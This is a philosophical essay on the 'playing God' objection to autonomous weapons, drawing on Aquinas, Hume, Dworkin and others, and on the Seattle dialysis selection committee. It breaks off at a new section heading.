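# The "Playing God" Objection to Letting Machines Decide Who Lives and Who Dies

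## What the objection says and the two kinds of authority it involves

The "playing God" objection to autonomous weapons is the claim that a human or a machine wrongs other people by making a life-and-death decision without the right to make it. An autonomous weapon is, roughly, one that picks and attacks its own targets after a person has switched it on. People who raise the objection hold that a machine has no right to decide who dies, and some add that no human has the right to let it.

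People used the phrase "playing God" before autonomous weapons existed. In arguments about genetic engineering and IVF, it usually means interfering with nature. It can also mean deciding who will live when not everyone can be saved, and this narrower sense applies to war. Critics have long found the phrase vague. Their complaint is fair, because people use it for both a doctrine about God and a worry about faulty software, which call for quite different replies.

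Governments have argued about these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). On 21 November 2026, countries agreed to open a path towards an international agreement to regulate them, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Most states favoured a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia, which have the technology, were reluctant. Campaigners and a number of governments want an outright ban.

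### Autonomous weapons and the human "loop"

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and find that the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch use similar wording. The definition is so broad that it includes landmines and anti-radiation missiles, which armies have had for decades. On a literal reading, it would also include a combat dog, or a chatbot that picks people online and aims propaganda at them.

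Some writers and governments have used stricter definitions of autonomy. Britain's Ministry of Defence once reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and said in the same document that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Other scholars require that the machine can change its own internal states. Lundgren and Wood object that such strict definitions settle the argument in advance. A weapon that rewrote its own rules in the field could not pass the legal checks that states must run on new weapons, so any weapon that met this definition of autonomy would already be banned.

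Diplomats have had similar trouble agreeing on a definition. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) working under the CCW adopted its report on 4 September 2026, and the Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that the treaty's 128 member states had agreed on the basic elements of a definition. The agreed wording, which Lundgren and Wood quote, covers systems that can find, choose and attack a target with deadly results without a human operator stepping in. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that many delegations had wanted to drop the word "lethal", partly because lethality is an effect of a weapon and not a feature of it. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that nobody should read the text as requiring constant direct human control. The European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, titled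 its 2026 post on the report *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems: Consensus Without Agreement?*

The broad definition, a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once switched on, suits the playing God objection best. It leaves open whether the machine understands anything. It also covers landmines, so the objector has to explain why a drone usurps an authority that a landmine does not, or accept that the objection applies to landmines too.

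Much of the debate concerns people's role in the weapon's "loop", the cycle from spotting a target to firing at it. MacIntosh (2021) explains in *Fire and Forget* that with a human in the loop, the machine will not kill unless a person authorises each kill. With a human on the loop, it will kill unless a person vetoes the kill. If nobody has either role, the human is out of the loop. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) divides the cycle into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Many existing weapons are semi-autonomous because machines do everything except decide.

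Sources disagree about whether a weapon with a human "on the loop" is autonomous. The US definition expressly counts it as autonomous, while the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) treats it as semi-autonomous, giving the example of a rifle that chooses when to fire at a target a person has chosen. The entry also considers whether a commander who turns on a sentry gun is on the loop, since the commander can also turn it off. It answers that the gun is still fully autonomous because, once on, it selects and engages targets by itself. It concedes that the difference is one of degree, and an off switch is little use if the gun fires faster than anyone can reach it.

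### The objection in steps

Set out as an argument, the objection runs as follows.

1. Only someone with the right standing may decide that a person dies.
2. Whoever takes that decision without the standing wrongs the person who dies.
3. Once someone switches on an autonomous weapon, the machine takes decisions of this kind.
4. No machine has the standing.
5. No human may hand the decision to something that lacks the standing, and a human who does so also wrongs the person who dies.

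Conclusion: when an autonomous weapon kills, the machine wrongs the person it kills, and so does the human who handed the decision over.

Nothing on the list concerns accuracy. A machine that never missed would be as guilty as one that often did.

Some people deny premise 3 because they think machines do not decide anything. Premise 4 has a religious defence, that only God may decide who lives and who dies, but in its simplest form this seems to deny human soldiers that authority too. Premise 5 would then add little, since no human ever had the authority it forbids handing over. *Machines Should Not Decide Who Dies in War* (2026), an opinion piece in National Review, avoids this difficulty. It asks who ought to possess ultimate authority over life, yet holds that soldiers may kill enemies and AI may not. On that version, humans do have a share of the authority, and the objection depends entirely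 on the claim that they cannot pass it to a machine.

The most direct attack on premise 5 comes from MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, which points out that delegation is common throughout law and war. Legislators make laws that judges interpret and police enforce, and an army sends out soldiers it does not directly control. On this view, deploying a robot is not much different. The robot does not need to pass what MacIntosh calls a "God level moral Turing test", which would mean matching an all-knowing moral agent in every circumstance, because nobody asks that of a corporal or a judge. It only needs to do its part as well as fallible humans do theirs.

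This shows that delegation is normal, but it does not quite show that authority can be delegated to anything competent. Every delegation in MacIntosh's examples is from one person to another, whereas the objector is complaining about delegation from a person to a machine.

According to the conclusion, both the machine and the human do wrong, but in different ways. The machine is accused of usurpation, which means exercising an authority that belongs to someone else, and the human of something closer to abdication. Suppose a fault switches on a weapon in its storage shed and it kills a passer-by. If anything has usurped an authority, the weapon has, but nobody handed that authority over. If a commander instead draws lots to decide which of two villages to shell, there is no usurper, since a lot is not an agent, but the commander may still have abdicated. If machines are not moral agents either,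 calling one a usurper is perhaps only a figure of speech, and the serious accusation is against the person who deployed it.

The legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell makes the accusation in that form. In MacIntosh's summary, she argues that leaving a human out at the moment before the kill abdicates moral and legal responsibility for it. MacIntosh likens that moment to the last telephone call to a governor who might still stay an execution. He replies that no one can stop a bullet at the skin and reconsider, so a rule requiring reconsideration at the point of impact would forbid guns. This reply works against a demand about timing, but it is weaker against the demand that a human choose the person to be killed, because whoever fires a gun has usually done that.

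### Position authority and selection authority

"Deciding who dies" covers two decisions that different people, or a person and a machine, can make separately. *Position authority* is the standing, held by office or status, to decide that people may be killed or left to die at all. *Selection authority* is the power to pick which people die. These are working labels, not established terms in the literature.

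Suppose a commander orders a weapon with three munitions to attack armoured vehicles inside a marked area that holds twelve. All twelve crews are enemy soldiers and, on the usual view of war, liable to be killed, meaning that through their conduct or role they have lost the right not to be killed in these circumstances. The commander has decided that the weapon will hit three crews, but the weapon selects which three. The order does not favour any of the 220 possible sets of three.

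The commander kept and exercised position authority. The weapon received most of the selection authority, but not all of it, because "armoured vehicles in this area" already excludes the fuel trucks, the farmhouse and everything beyond the boundary. The weapon still counts as autonomous despite this division. The GGE's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from December, stated that a system still fits the description when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.

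Small changes to the case can change who holds each kind of authority. If the weapon has twelve munitions and orders to use them all, it has nothing left to select. The commander has condemned every crew, and the machine only carries out the order. Anyone who objects only to machines picking people should find this version less troubling than the first, even though nine more crews die, which is an odd result, though not an absurd one. If the weapon instead judges for itself whether the situation calls for an attack, it begins to acquire position authority, and the commander can no longer say "I decided that three crews would die".

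Writers on autonomous weapons have drawn similar distinctions. MacIntosh distinguishes between a person who decides that someone will have to die and leaves a machine to carry out the decision, and a person who lets a machine decide whether anyone has to die. He adds that commanders already leave much of the choice to subordinates, and often cannot say in advance who will be killed, how, or when. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, sorts the weapons by scale, from munitions that a person launches at a target or set of targets to a hypothetical planning system that could decide whether to attack and then direct other machines. Horowitz thought the planning system was the furthest from reality and the most worrying. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, asks whether machines that entered hostilities with no human oversight could meet just war theory's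 requirements for starting a war, and notes that this question has drawn less attention than how such machines would behave once the fighting had begun. In the terms above, most of the published argument is about selection.

It is not obvious that selecting who dies is what matters morally. MacIntosh compares throwing a grenade into a room of people who must be stopped to save many others with running around the same room at great speed and pushing shrapnel into each body by hand, choosing who gets the fatal pieces. The injuries are the same, but he judges the second act worse. When everyone is equally liable to be killed, he thinks that choosing person by person is arbitrary and that it may be better if no human does it. When the people differ, for example if one is a psychopath and another is unlikely ever to harm anyone, he thinks careful individual choice is needed. As far as the commander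 knows, the twelve crews are all equally liable.

### Three readings of the objection

People who agree that a machine should not decide who dies may have different reasons, and different evidence would change their minds.

On the *metaphysical reading*, the objection is a claim about what God, humans and machines are, and its truth does not depend on how well the machine performs. This reading covers the claim about God and also a secular argument, which Heller (2023) describes and disputes in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. According to that argument, a decision to use lethal force requires a combatant to suffer psychologically and to risk sacrifice, which no machine can do.

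The *practical reading* takes the objection as a claim about error, abuse, accountability or other effects, all of which better machines or rules could answer. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) refers to studies suggesting that countries start conflicts more readily when they can send autonomous systems instead of troops. Another possible effect is the responsibility gap, where a machine does a wrong for which no one can fairly be blamed. Horowitz imagines a robot soldier that executes civilians while clearing a building. The programmer never foresaw the situation, and the commander could not have predicted the behaviour. Armies could still hold the commander to account, as they do for the crimes of a unit. That would make commanders careful, but Horowitz doubts it would be fair to one who was not at fault.

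A claim about what machines are can still belong to the practical reading. Heller also describes critics who think autonomous weapons will never be able to obey the laws of war because machines lack human understanding and compassion. Their objection is to what the weapons would do, so it would no longer hold if a weapon did obey those laws.

On the *respect-based reading*, the objection is a claim about what people owe one another. It does not assume that God exists or depend on results. In the version given by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, a machine cannot grasp the value of a human life, so the human who sends it to kill disrespects the people it targets. Because the wrong is one human's disrespect for another, this version applies even if the machine decides nothing.

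MacIntosh answers appeals to dignity with the example of a thirsty traveller in the desert who receives water from a supply drone programmed to find people in the hottest places. Nobody would refuse the water because a machine had chosen them, MacIntosh argues, so being chosen by a machine is no reason to object to harm either. This has some force against the idea that being singled out by a machine is degrading in itself, but much less against an objection about authority, because killing someone requires special standing and giving them water does not. MacIntosh's other answer is harder to rebut. Even if death by robot is bad in itself, it can be worth accepting to avoid something worse, just as people rightly accept the pain of grasping a hot doorknob to escape a burning house.

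### The equal-performance test

One way to find out which reading a person holds is to ask whether they would still object if the machine made no more errors than people do and someone were accountable for what it does.

In a hypothetical example, people choosing targets hit the wrong one in 50 of 1,000 attacks, while a machine does so in 20. An officer accepts responsibility for every strike, and a court can enforce that responsibility.

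Someone who holds the practical reading should now drop the objection, provided the other bad effects, such as easier wars, can also be answered. They should probably even support the machines, since keeping people in charge leads to thirty more wrong strikes in every thousand. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports an argument of this kind, that restricting the weapons becomes ethically problematic if they would kill fewer innocents. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow also argues that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have acknowledged.

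The practical objector can still fairly object on one ground, that an average doesn't always show a change in who suffers. The machine's twenty might include a school bus that no human would have mistaken for a tank, so a critic could reasonably ask for a list of the cases as well as the total.

On the metaphysical reading, a machine cannot hold authority over life, so the objection stands whether the figure is 20 in 100, 2 in 100 or zero. The objection should also remain on the respect-based reading, but there is more room for a trade-off. A person can believe that the machine's targets suffer a real wrong and still conclude that thirty fewer mistakes justify it, as with the doorknob.

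So the test identifies the practical objector but doesn't distinguish between the other two. Varying consent might. Suppose the soldiers on both sides agreed, freely and with full information, to face each other's machines. People can often waive what others owe them, so someone who objects out of respect would have at least some reason to relent, but someone who thinks that life belongs to God would have none, because on that view the soldiers' lives aren't theirs to give away.

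## Aquinas and Hume on whether life and death are reserved to God

Christian writers developed the belief that people's lives are not theirs to give away largely in arguments about suicide. Suicide is a useful first test for the metaphysical reading because the person who dies also makes the decision, so the claim that the decision belonged to God can be examined without the complications of delegation or mistaken targets.

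### Aquinas's argument against suicide

In *The Summa Theologica* (English edition, 1947), the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas gives three reasons why nobody may kill themselves (Second Part of the Second Part, question 64, on murder, article 5). First, everything naturally loves itself and tries to go on existing, so suicide goes against nature and against the charity that people owe themselves. Second, each person is part of a community, so suicide injures the community. Third, life is a gift that remains subject to God's power, so whoever takes their own life sins against God.

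Only the reason about God's gift is a version of the playing God objection. In support of it, Aquinas compares a person who takes their own life to someone who kills another man's slave and so wrongs the slave's master. He also compares them to someone who "usurps to himself judgment of a matter not entrusted to him", because only God may pronounce sentence of death and life.

The slave comparison is about property, while the judge comparison is about jurisdiction. The difference is important because a person can usurp a judge's place and still reach the right verdict. In question 60, Aquinas says a lawful judgment needs a just intention, authority, and enough certainty. He calls a judgment without authority "usurpation" and one without certainty "rash". Someone who holds no office but executes a murderer on excellent evidence has usurped a judgment without being rash.

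Aquinas considers an objection much like the equal-performance test, that justice should not depend on who declares it, just as truth does not depend on who tells it. He answers that to judge is to interpret the law by applying it to a particular case, and that interpreting a law belongs to the same authority that made it. Competence alone therefore does not give an outsider the authority to judge.

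Aquinas also considers someone who wants to escape an unhappy life. He says free will makes people masters of themselves in the affairs of this life, but the passage from this life to the next depends on God's power.

### Hume's reply

The Scottish philosopher David Hume tries in *Of Suicide* to free suicide from "every imputation of guilt or blame". He prepared the essay for a publication that he abandoned in 1755. A London publisher brought it out in 1783, after Hume's death, in *Essays on Suicide, and the Immortality of the Soul*, with remarks that the editor added as an "Antidote to the Poison".

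Hume barely states the view he is attacking because his readers knew it well. The Open University's *Do We Have a Duty to God Not to Commit Suicide* describes it as the claim that nobody except God should take a life, and notes that people would later express this as a charge of playing God. Hume was an agnostic, according to the Open University, but here he argues from within a religious view to show that even someone who believes that God governs the world should accept that suicide can be permissible.

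Hume first argues that God governs the world indirectly. Stones and rivers follow general laws of matter and motion, while people and animals act through the senses, passions and judgment that God gave them. God does not reserve any events for his own direct action, or if he does, nobody can observe it, so a house that collapses under its own weight is no more God's doing than one that people pull down.

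Human lives depend on the same laws, so a flood drowns people and animals alike. If God had kept control over human death for himself, that would be an exception to the way he runs everything else, and Hume sees no sign of one.

If encroaching on God's office means disturbing the general laws, everybody does it all the time, since people who build houses or sail ships also change what nature would otherwise have done. Hume mentions that some people condemned inoculation against smallpox as usurping the business of providence, an early example of this complaint being made against a medical technique. Anyone who accepts houses and ships has to explain why ending a life is different. One possible explanation is that human life is too important to leave to human prudence. Hume answers that a human life matters no more to the universe than an oyster's, and that nature has left it to human prudence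 anyway.

His best-known argument assumes for a moment that his opponents are right. If a stone is falling on my head and I turn it aside, I live longer than the laws of motion would have allowed. In steps:

1. If God has reserved the length of human lives to himself, anyone who changes the length of a life usurps God's authority.
2. A person who turns aside a falling stone changes the length of a life.
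3. That person usurps nothing.

Conclusion: God has not reserved the length of human lives to himself.

### What a believer can answer

The argument is valid, and few believers would deny that people may dodge stones, so the weak point is step 1. Someone looking after a friend's house may put out a fire without asking but may not burn the house down, although both acts change how long the house stands. Similarly, God might allow people to preserve life but forbid them to end it. This fits Aquinas's comparison with another man's slave, since a passer-by who pulled the slave out of a river would not wrong the master.

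This answer works fairly well for suicide but is harder to apply to war, where one act often shortens some lives and lengthens others. A missile that kills a gun crew may save the village they were shelling, and a rule that allows people to lengthen lives but not to shorten them doesn't settle whether to fire it.

A believer can also object that Hume confuses power with permission. Hume shows that nobody can upset God's government of the world, since every human power comes from God. But Aquinas's complaint was about who has the authority to end a life. A bank clerk's key to the safe doesn't give the clerk the right to take the money. If acts were innocent because they fall within providence, murder would be innocent too.

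Hume accepts that a person can displease God by disturbing society, and he thinks we can recognise such acts by the remorse and blame they cause. This is a large concession, because it means an act can fall entirely within God's plan and still be wrong in God's eyes. Whether suicide is such an act must then depend on something other than the laws of motion. Hume does offer other grounds for defending suicide, arguing that a person who dies does society no harm but only stops doing it good, and that no text of scripture forbids suicide.

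Hume points out that if my life were not my own, it would be wrong to risk it, yet people honour heroes who do. Aquinas's article on self-defence offers an answer, because it distinguishes what a person intends from what happens beside the intention. The hero intends a rescue, and the risk to his own life is beside that intention. Hume also considers the old comparison of a person to a sentinel whom God has posted in this life and who may not leave until recalled. He replies that nothing happens without providence, so a person worn out by pain may conclude that the recall has come. This is probably his weakest argument, because it would let any sentinel treat his own wish to leave as an order to go.

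Hume therefore refutes the simple claim that all control over the time of death belongs to God, but he leaves open whether God has authorised some killings and not others.

Even if Hume is entirely right, much of the objection to autonomous weapons would remain, because his essay defends only a person's authority over their own life. In a note, he says that the commandment against killing covers "only the killing of others, over whose life we have no authority". The people a weapon attacks are others in this sense. Hume's phrase is still a claim about authority, but we could lack that authority because of what we owe to one another rather than to God, which is close to the respect-based reading.

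### Soldiers, executioners and swords

If God alone may decide that someone dies, a soldier who shoots an enemy usurps God's authority as much as a drone does. Pacifists can accept that, but most people who raise the objection are not pacifists. The Catholic Church, for example, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons but has long taught that some wars are just. Hume uses the same difficulty against his own opponents. He says that a condemned man who kills himself before his execution invades the business of providence no more than the magistrate who ordered it.

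In article 3 of question 64, Aquinas says that rulers may put criminals to death because they have charge of the common good. He compares the community to a body and the criminal to a diseased limb, which a physician may cut off if entrusted with the body's care. A private person may not kill a criminal, however much the criminal deserves it. In self-defence, private people may use force that turns out to kill, but only those with public authority, such as soldiers, may intend to kill, and even they sin if they act from private hatred.

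On this account, God does not reserve all authority over death to himself. Rulers have position authority (see section 1), and soldiers act under it. But Aquinas says nobody is his own judge, so nobody has the authority to kill themselves, not even a ruler.

Aquinas relies here on a comparison from Augustine's fifth-century work *The City of God*. Augustine says that someone may kill without being guilty of murder when God has made an exception to his own law, either through a general law or by a special command to one person, such as Abraham, who was ready to kill his son. Whoever kills under such a command is, in the English translation, "but the sword in the hand of him who uses it" and is not responsible for the death.

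The translation describes this person as someone "to whom authority is delegated". In the original Latin, which Aquinas quotes, the person owes service to the one who commands. Whether a machine is more like a delegate or a servant matters a good deal, because a delegate makes decisions on another's behalf, while a servant may only carry them out.

Neither writer can quite mean that a soldier is a mere instrument, like a sword. Aquinas says that an executioner must refuse to carry out a sentence that contains an "inexcusable error", since otherwise the men who executed the martyrs would have an excuse. If the sentence is not plainly unjust, the executioner has no right to review it, and the judge is the one who kills. The executioner therefore has very little to decide, but he must be able to refuse a plainly unjust sentence.

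### The rule that a delegate may not delegate

These exceptions allow the objector to repair the claim that only God may decide who dies. The objector can say that God lent humans some of this authority and that they may not lend it to anything else.

The usual text for the claim that God lends humans the authority to kill is Genesis 9:6, in which God tells Noah, "Whoso sheddeth man's blood, by man shall his blood be shed", and gives as the reason that he made man in his own image. The verse fits executions better than wars, since an enemy conscript may have shed no blood. Some translators take the Hebrew to mean "for man" rather than "by man", which makes it less clear that God is appointing humans to do anything. To support the authority of rulers in general, Christians cite Romans 13:4, which calls the secular power God's minister.

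The ban on lending the authority again comes from an old legal maxim, *delegatus non potest delegare*, "a delegate may not delegate". There is good sense in it. People who appoint an agent have often chosen that agent for their judgment, and they want to know whom to call to account. They lose both if the agent passes the job to a stranger. The repaired argument is:

1. Authority over human life belongs to God.
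2. God has given human beings a limited share of it.
3. Someone who holds authority as a delegate may not pass it on without the giver's permission.
4. God has not given humans permission to pass this authority to machines.

Conclusion: humans who let a machine decide who dies exceed their authority, and the machine has none.

This is an improvement because it explains how a soldier may kill while a machine may not, regardless of how often either misses. It also gives a reason for the claim that the National Review article's argument requires, that people who share in the authority over life cannot pass it to others.

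But premise 3 seems too strict. Rulers appoint judges, judges instruct executioners, and sovereigns send soldiers. In article 4 Aquinas forbids clergy to kill, yet he allows bishops who are also princes to have others carry out death sentences by their authority. Canon 137 of the Catholic Church's 1983 Code of Canon Law also allows a person to whom the Holy See has delegated executive power to pass it on, unless the Holy See has forbidden this or chose that person for their personal qualities. Common-law courts likewise treat the maxim as a presumption, which the terms of a grant can override.

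The objector may be able to rely on the exception for personal qualities. Perhaps God gave this authority to humans because they are made in God's image and can recognise an unjust order and answer for what they do. A king could then pass the authority to a general, and the general to a corporal, because they are creatures of the same kind, but none of them could pass it to a machine. Aquinas's example of the executioner supports this, since only something that can recognise injustice can refuse a plainly unjust sentence. MacIntosh's examples of ordinary delegation would not be evidence against it, because they all involve one person delegating to another.

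But the rule about delegation now adds little to the argument. The argument depends on the claim that only a certain kind of being can hold authority over life, which is what the objection was meant to prove. A believer may find it plausible that authority given to creatures in God's image was meant to stay with them, but someone who does not already think so has no new reason to.

A secular objector can put the community in God's place, as Aquinas partly does when he bases killing by public authority on the care of the common good. Soldiers would then get their authority to kill from their fellow citizens, and a general who passed it to a machine without the citizens' permission would exceed it. This version is easier to defend than the religious one, but a parliament could defeat it by passing a law that grants the permission. It also gives enemy soldiers little ground for complaint, because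 they do not belong to the community whose permission is needed. Yet it is hard to see how a vote in that community could decide whether a machine wrongs them.

### Whether a machine is only a sword

The repaired argument assumes that someone delegates authority to a machine. But a machine might be more like a sword than a soldier is, and nobody delegates authority to a sword.

Aquinas distinguishes inanimate from animate instruments in a discussion of priests, *Whether the minister's intention is required for the validity of a sacrament*. An inanimate instrument has no intention of its own, only the motion that its user gives it. An animate instrument, such as a minister, also moves itself, so it must intend to do what its principal wants done. Elsewhere Aquinas writes that an arrow flies to the target as though its own reason directed it, when the reason is the archer's, and that the same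 holds for clocks and all engines. He would probably have said the same of an autonomous weapon.

If so, the weapon decides nothing, and premise 3 of the original objection is false. The commander kills with a drone as a swordsman kills with a sword. Some defenders of autonomous weapons similarly hold that the weapons extend a human will.

An archer, however, picks the target before releasing the arrow, while the commander in section 1 who sent a weapon with three munitions against twelve armoured vehicles had no particular crew in mind. Aquinas's article on the sacraments helps somewhat with the delay between the order and the kill. He says that a priest whose mind wanders during a baptism still baptises validly because his original intention carries through. The article helps less with the choice of target, since the priest still has one particular child at the font.

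If the machine is nevertheless an instrument, every judgment it appears to make is the commander's. The commander has authority, so there is no usurpation. But the commander may still be guilty of rashness, Aquinas's word for judging without enough certainty. A commander who sends a weapon with poor sensors into a crowded town condemns people on slight evidence. Better sensors or a narrower order could fix that, so this complaint belongs to the practical reading.

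The metaphysical objector is therefore in an awkward position. The usual reason for denying machines authority is that they have no mind or conscience. But the less mind a machine has, the more it resembles a sword, which is a tool and cannot usurp God's authority. If a machine had enough of a mind to count as a delegate, it would be less obvious that it was unfit to be one.

There may be a position between these. The objector could say that the machine replaces a human judgment but is not the kind of thing that can judge, so nobody has judged the people it kills. The wrong would then be the commander's abdication, which would remain however accurate the machine was. This is probably the most defensible version of the metaphysical reading, but it needs an extra premise, that some human must pass judgment on each person who is to die. Gunners who shell a trench do not do that, so an objector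 who adds the premise has to condemn a good deal of ordinary artillery fire as well. Aquinas does not seem to require it of soldiers either, since he says that they kill the enemy by the authority of their sovereign.

### "Playing God" without God

Many people who talk of playing God do not mean that life and death are reserved to God. The Uehiro Centre's *Is Playing God Just a Meaningless Phrase* (2010) argues that the phrase can be an independent objection in a religious sense but reduces to other objections in a secular sense. Several philosophers have given more specific secular accounts of it.

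Ronald Dworkin's *Playing God* (1999), an essay on genetics in the magazine Prospect, starts from people's belief that playing God is wrong in itself, apart from any bad consequences. Dworkin finds this belief unclear. He argues that it cannot be wrong to resist nature, because people who invent penicillin do that. He suggests that morality depends on a boundary between chance and choice, or between what people are given and what they are responsible for doing with it, and he calls this boundary the "spine of our morality". A person born with a disability can blame nobody for it, but if parents and geneticists had chosen the person's genes, they could be blamed, and settled ideas about responsibility would no longer fit.

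Dworkin gives two earlier cases in which people used the phrase "playing God". After scientists split the atom, people had to reconsider how far leaders should go to protect their own soldiers, because the old conviction could now justify far greater slaughter. When doctors became able to keep dying patients alive after life had ceased to mean anything to them, people had to reconsider euthanasia. In both cases, technology had turned something that used to happen to people into something they chose. Dworkin thinks people are frightened less by the thought that the new choice is wrong than by the thought that they no longer know what is wrong.

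Autonomous weapons arguably move the boundary between chance and choice in both directions. Which soldier a shell kills has always been partly luck. If software ranks the targets, some of that luck becomes a choice, which an engineer may have made in an office a year earlier. (Lotteries for scarce medical treatment deliberately do the reverse.) At the same time, some killings that a rifleman would once have chosen become ones that no soldier chose.

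Dworkin's account explains why people might be uneasy about this, but he did not think the unease justified a ban. He called it "a challenge we must take up, rather than a reason for turning back". His account therefore supports the practical reading at most, since new rules about who is responsible for what could meet the challenge. It does complicate the equal-performance test slightly. When a machine first became as accurate as a soldier, people would still be uneasy because they would still be working out whom to blame.

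In *Playing God*, Simons (2022) extends the idea of a boundary by arguing that societies need sharp lines between life and death, or between persons and things, even where the real differences are gradual. Religion traditionally supplied these lines and protected them from endless dispute. Simons thinks that people who accuse scientists of playing God are accusing them of redrawing such lines without the standing to do so. The line between a sword and a delegate could be one of these. No discovery seems likely to settle how much target selection a weapon must do before it stops being a tool, but a treaty has to put the line somewhere. This account doesn't fit neatly into any of the three readings, because it doesn't depend on what machines are or how they perform.

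C. A. J. Coady understands playing God as overreaching. In its religious form, as Simons quotes it, this means presumptuously taking on matters that "are really in the care of God". Coady thinks that people without religion can also make sense of the charge by considering what God would be like if there were one. On this account, humans go wrong when they act as if they had the knowledge, power and goodness that such a God would have. Writing about human enhancement, Coady identifies the worry as "unjustified confidence in knowledge, power, and virtue", as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Human Enhancement*.

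In *How to Play the "Playing God" Card*, Mizrahi turns a similar idea into a checklist and applies it to lethal autonomous weapons. The checklist asks whether the weapons could get out of human control, have unforeseen consequences, or be misused. The more often the answer is yes, the stronger the argument that using them amounts to playing God. Mizrahi insists that this is not an argument from bad consequences, because it rests on a comparison between humans and the idea of a perfect being. That seems doubtful, since each question is about what might go wrong, and an engineer or a lawmaker could change the answers.

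Coady's account therefore supports the practical reading, and Simons shows why it could hardly support the metaphysical one. If the fault lies in humans' limited abilities, people with greater abilities could use the same technology without fault, and it is unclear how much ability would be enough. Those limits also change over time, so an operation that would have been reckless in 1850 may be routine today.

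It is not clear that the charge of overreaching counts against machines in particular. Human armies have also got out of control, had consequences that nobody foresaw and served bad rulers, so the answer to all three of Mizrahi's questions is yes for them too. It would help to compare machines with people. Suppose the machine hits fewer wrong targets than people do, as in the example in section 1. If playing God means trusting human judgment more than it deserves, the commander who insists on keeping people in charge of targeting may be the one playing God.

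## Choosing patients for dialysis in Seattle and for livers in Britain

Doctors who had to choose whom to save faced the charge of playing God decades before anyone made it against drones. Medical cases let us examine the authority to choose without also asking who may kill, because nobody attacks the patients who go without treatment. In Seattle in the 1960s, a committee of citizens chose which patients received dialysis. Since 2018, Britain has used a formula to make much of the choice among people who need a new liver.

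### The committee in Seattle

Kidney machines existed before 1960, but they were little use to people with permanent kidney failure, because doctors had to cut into a blood vessel at every session. In 1960 the Seattle physician Belding Scribner devised a U-shaped plastic tube that stayed in the patient's forearm, so a machine could clean the blood repeatedly for years. The Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in 1962 with three beds. According to University of Washington Magazine's *A stroke of genius saved countless lives with dialysis*, the center had room for 12 patients, but 60 needed a place.

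The doctors did not want to choose among their own patients. They proposed that a board of physicians first reject anyone medically or psychiatrically unsuitable, and a lay committee then choose among the rest. The county medical society appointed a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon, who served anonymously and without pay. The journalist Shana Alexander (1962) made the committee famous with a report in Life magazine.

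When the seven members first met, in the summer of 1961, two kidney specialists told them there were no guidelines. The specialists recommended rejecting everyone over 45, because older patients tended to develop other complications. They also recommended rejecting children, because the treatment might terrify them and because each child accepted could mean turning away a parent. The members later required candidates to live in Washington State, since its taxpayers had helped to fund the research. One member admitted that this rule was arbitrary. By Alexander's account, the rules improved each remaining candidate's odds from one in 50 to about one in four.

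The committee compared the remaining candidates by age, sex, marital status, number of dependants, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation and future potential. Members knew the candidates only by number.

Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. Five candidates competed for two places. A housewife from Walla Walla could not afford to move her family to Seattle. A chemist and an accountant had the best education. An aircraft worker had six children but was already too ill to work, and a small businessman had three children and was active in his church, which the surgeon took as a sign of character. The labour leader pointed out that a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than a widow with six. After an hour and a half they chose the aircraft worker and the businessman. By November 1962 the committee had picked five patients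 and expected to pick five more by year's end, but it would not disclose how many candidates it had considered.

### Judging social worth

Alexander concluded sourly from the committee's record that a candidate would be wise to father many children, throw away all his money and fall ill when few other men were dying of the same disease. Part of her complaint was that a patient's fate depended on who else happened to be on the list that month.

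Other critics objected to the values the committee applied. The Los Angeles Times' *Questions of Life and Death* quotes a line from the UCLA Law Review in 1968: "The Pacific Northwest is no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys." The newspaper adds that doctors and ethicists later found that middle-aged, middle-class white men had the best chance of a place. John Darrah, the committee's minister, told the newspaper that the members were never conscious of such a bias, but that a committee with their backgrounds would naturally lean that way.

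In 1963 an Asian-American man whom the committee had rejected as too old came to a meeting with his lawyer and pleaded for his life. The members were so shaken that they bent the age rule and accepted him. It is hard to wish they had refused him, but they judged other people over 45 only on their files.

When Darrah was invited to serve, his first response was "I do not choose to play God". A doctor changed his mind by saying that the candidates would all die within weeks without treatment, and that the committee would only decide who got a chance of longer life. The minister told Alexander that he still felt he had no right to make these decisions, though the correct choice had seemed clear to him in every case. Someone who thinks he chose correctly but doubts his right to choose is not worried about error, so his objection would survive the equal-performance test. The banker had a similar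 doubt and eased it by telling himself that the committee was picking subjects for an experiment.

The committee's work ended because more treatment became available, not because anyone found a better way to choose patients. According to Northwest Kidney Centers' *Magic Moment*, the committee refused Caroline Helm, a high-school student, because she was under 18 and had lupus. Scribner disagreed strongly and asked colleagues at the university for help, and Helm was soon on dialysis at home with her mother assisting. Home treatment freed beds at the centre, and the committee dissolved in 1967, according to University of Washington Magazine. In 1972 Congress made patients with kidney failure eligible for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, which removed most of the need for such committees elsewhere. Sanford notes in *What Scribner Wrought* that writers have dated the birth of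 bioethics to the Seattle controversy.

### Merit or chance

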